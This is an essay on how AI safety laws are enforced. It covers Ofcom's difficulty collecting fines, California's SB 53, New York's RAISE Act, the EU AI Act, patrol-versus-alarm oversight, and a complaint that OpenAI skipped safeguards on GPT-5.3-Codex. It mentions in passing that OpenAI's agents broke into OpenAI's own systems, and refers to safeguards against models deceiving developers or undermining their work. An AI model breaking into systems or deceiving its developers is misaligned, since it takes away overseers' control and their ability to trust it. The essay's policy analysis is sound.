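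Most of the companies Ofcom has pursued are small and based abroad. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise it has to find the company's owners and assets in another country, whose courts may not recognise a British judgment. Some companies have registered in places where they have to disclose little about who runs them.

Ofcom can also ask a court to cut off a service's income or block it in Britain, but only while the service is breaking the rules. A site can therefore block British users, leave its fine unpaid and come back later. Ofcom needs almost as much evidence for a temporary order as for a permanent one. It suggested that Parliament let it seek these orders over an unpaid fine alone. It also suggested that the committee consider giving it a power to make companies act in urgent cases without first going to court.

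Ofcom expects large companies to be more likely to pay, and they usually have British assets that it could seize, so these figures don't show that OpenAI or Google would refuse. The letter is more relevant to a developer with no office in the country where people use its model. California could face the same difficulty in collecting a fine from a Chinese company. Anyone can also download an open model from abroad without the developer's help.

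Regulators may also lack expertise. California and Illinois send incident reports to their emergency agencies, which mostly deal with events such as wildfires and floods. New York has given the job to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Fees from developers will cover the office's costs and should help it hire specialists, but it can't match what AI companies pay. Britain's AI Security Institute has the specialists to test advanced models, but no legal power to make developers provide them.

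### Companies that write their own rules

SB 53 requires large developers to cover certain subjects in their frameworks, but doesn't specify what they must say about them. For example, a company has to explain how it decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk. It could set a very high threshold, follow its framework and still comply with the law.

The law may even encourage vagueness. A company can now be fined for continuing development past the point where it promised to pause, which makes the "may consider" wording of many earlier frameworks more attractive. Companies can also remove an inconvenient promise, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

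The EU's law is stronger here. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, regardless of what they wrote in their own documents. The European Commission can demand information, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. But under the code of practice, companies still define much of what counts as acceptable risk. As of early December, the Commission had held the power to fine them for only four months, so it is too early to tell how willing it is to overrule them.

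### Patrols and alarms

Any regulator has to find out when someone has broken the rules. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways the US Congress could oversee government agencies. In "police patrols", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work to look for problems. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to spot violations, complain and seek a remedy, and it responds when they do.

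McCubbins and Schwartz argued that politicians have good reason to prefer "fire alarms", which rely on complaints from the people affected, to "police patrols", in which politicians look for violations themselves. On patrol, they spend much of their time examining conduct that nobody objects to, and can miss violations outside their sample. With alarms, the people affected do much of the searching at their own expense, and politicians get credit for helping them. Congress could therefore seem to neglect its duties when it was relying on others to report problems.

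The AI laws use both methods. Illinois's yearly audits and the regular summaries of internal risks work like patrols. Protected reports by employees work like alarms, as do the reports of critical safety incidents that members of the public can send to the states. In California, though, officials must review the reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

In an early test of SB 53, a few weeks after it took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Midas was one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to get that rating. Midas said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving its developers or undermining their work, and that OpenAI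 hadn't applied them.

OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no definitive test for that ability, but its indirect tests and its own experts had suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it.

The complaint supports part of McCubbins and Schwartz's argument. Midas, a small charity, found a possible violation within days, at no cost to the state, by comparing OpenAI's framework with the system card for the new model. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish that kind of information, so other groups can make the same comparison in future. Officials could check the accusation against the documents without having to trust Midas.

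But only the attorney general can act on a complaint by seeking SB 53's fines, and the law sets no deadline for answering one. His office told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. There are fair reasons for that policy, since a public investigation can damage a company that did nothing wrong, but the policy also meant that Midas couldn't tell whether anyone was examining its complaint.

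A ruling would have been useful whichever side won. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no exception like this for failing to follow a framework. A court might have to decide whether a developer can rely on its own reading of an unclear promise. If developers can do this, they will have another reason to write unclear promises.

Outsiders can also raise an alarm only about problems they can see. Hugging Face noticed the July attack because it was the target. When OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems, there was no outside victim to complain. Customers can't report problems with a model that only employees use, so officials need either regular checks or employees who are willing to speak. Among the state laws, only Illinois's requires independent checks, and that requirement doesn't begin until 2028.

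### Should regulation replace voluntary dialogue?

Some critics think years of discussion with AI companies have achieved too little. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield, responding to OpenAI's halted release, told the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". He wanted governments, not companies, to lead in writing enforceable rules. The weakened pledges to pause support his case, because critics could object to the changes but could not stop them.

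Others fear that regulation would protect the largest companies from competition. A big developer can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more revenue than a small one. European privacy law provides some evidence of this. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that in the week after the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

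That objection is weak against the three state laws, because their most expensive duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The risk that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves seems more serious. Barez, who wants independent oversight, also worried about this.

Recent American AI legislation has become milder before passing into law. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. In New York, the RAISE Act originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Willkie (2025). The final maximums are $1 million and $3 million.

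MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed to use much of the Californian text and keep several of New York's own provisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her stated reason, which was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That complaint is reasonable, and similar rules in two states are easier to follow, but neither point explains why the fines had to fall by 90%.

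Campaigners, as well as companies, influence these laws. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of SB 53, lists three advocacy groups, including Encode, as the source of the bill. Without outside campaigners, California might not have had a law for the Midas Project to invoke.

A law can also become outdated. The states' threshold of 10²⁶ calculations is a rough way to identify dangerous models, and developers may learn to build equally capable ones with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would still have to pass them. New York's new office may be able to adapt faster because it can write rules itself, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

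Companies that write their own frameworks can update their tests whenever the technology changes, but they can weaken them just as easily. The EU's code of practice is a compromise between fixed rules and self-written ones. Independent experts drafted it with nearly a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaigners, whose comments helped settle the details. A company may refuse to sign, as Meta did, but it must then show the Commission that it meets the same legal duties in some other way.

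Replacing voluntary dialogue entirely with binding rules would also make changes slower. Anthropic and Meta wouldn't have changed their products within days if their critics had needed to prove a violation first. Binding rules are more useful when a company has a strong reason to resist, for example because a safety test would delay a profitable launch.
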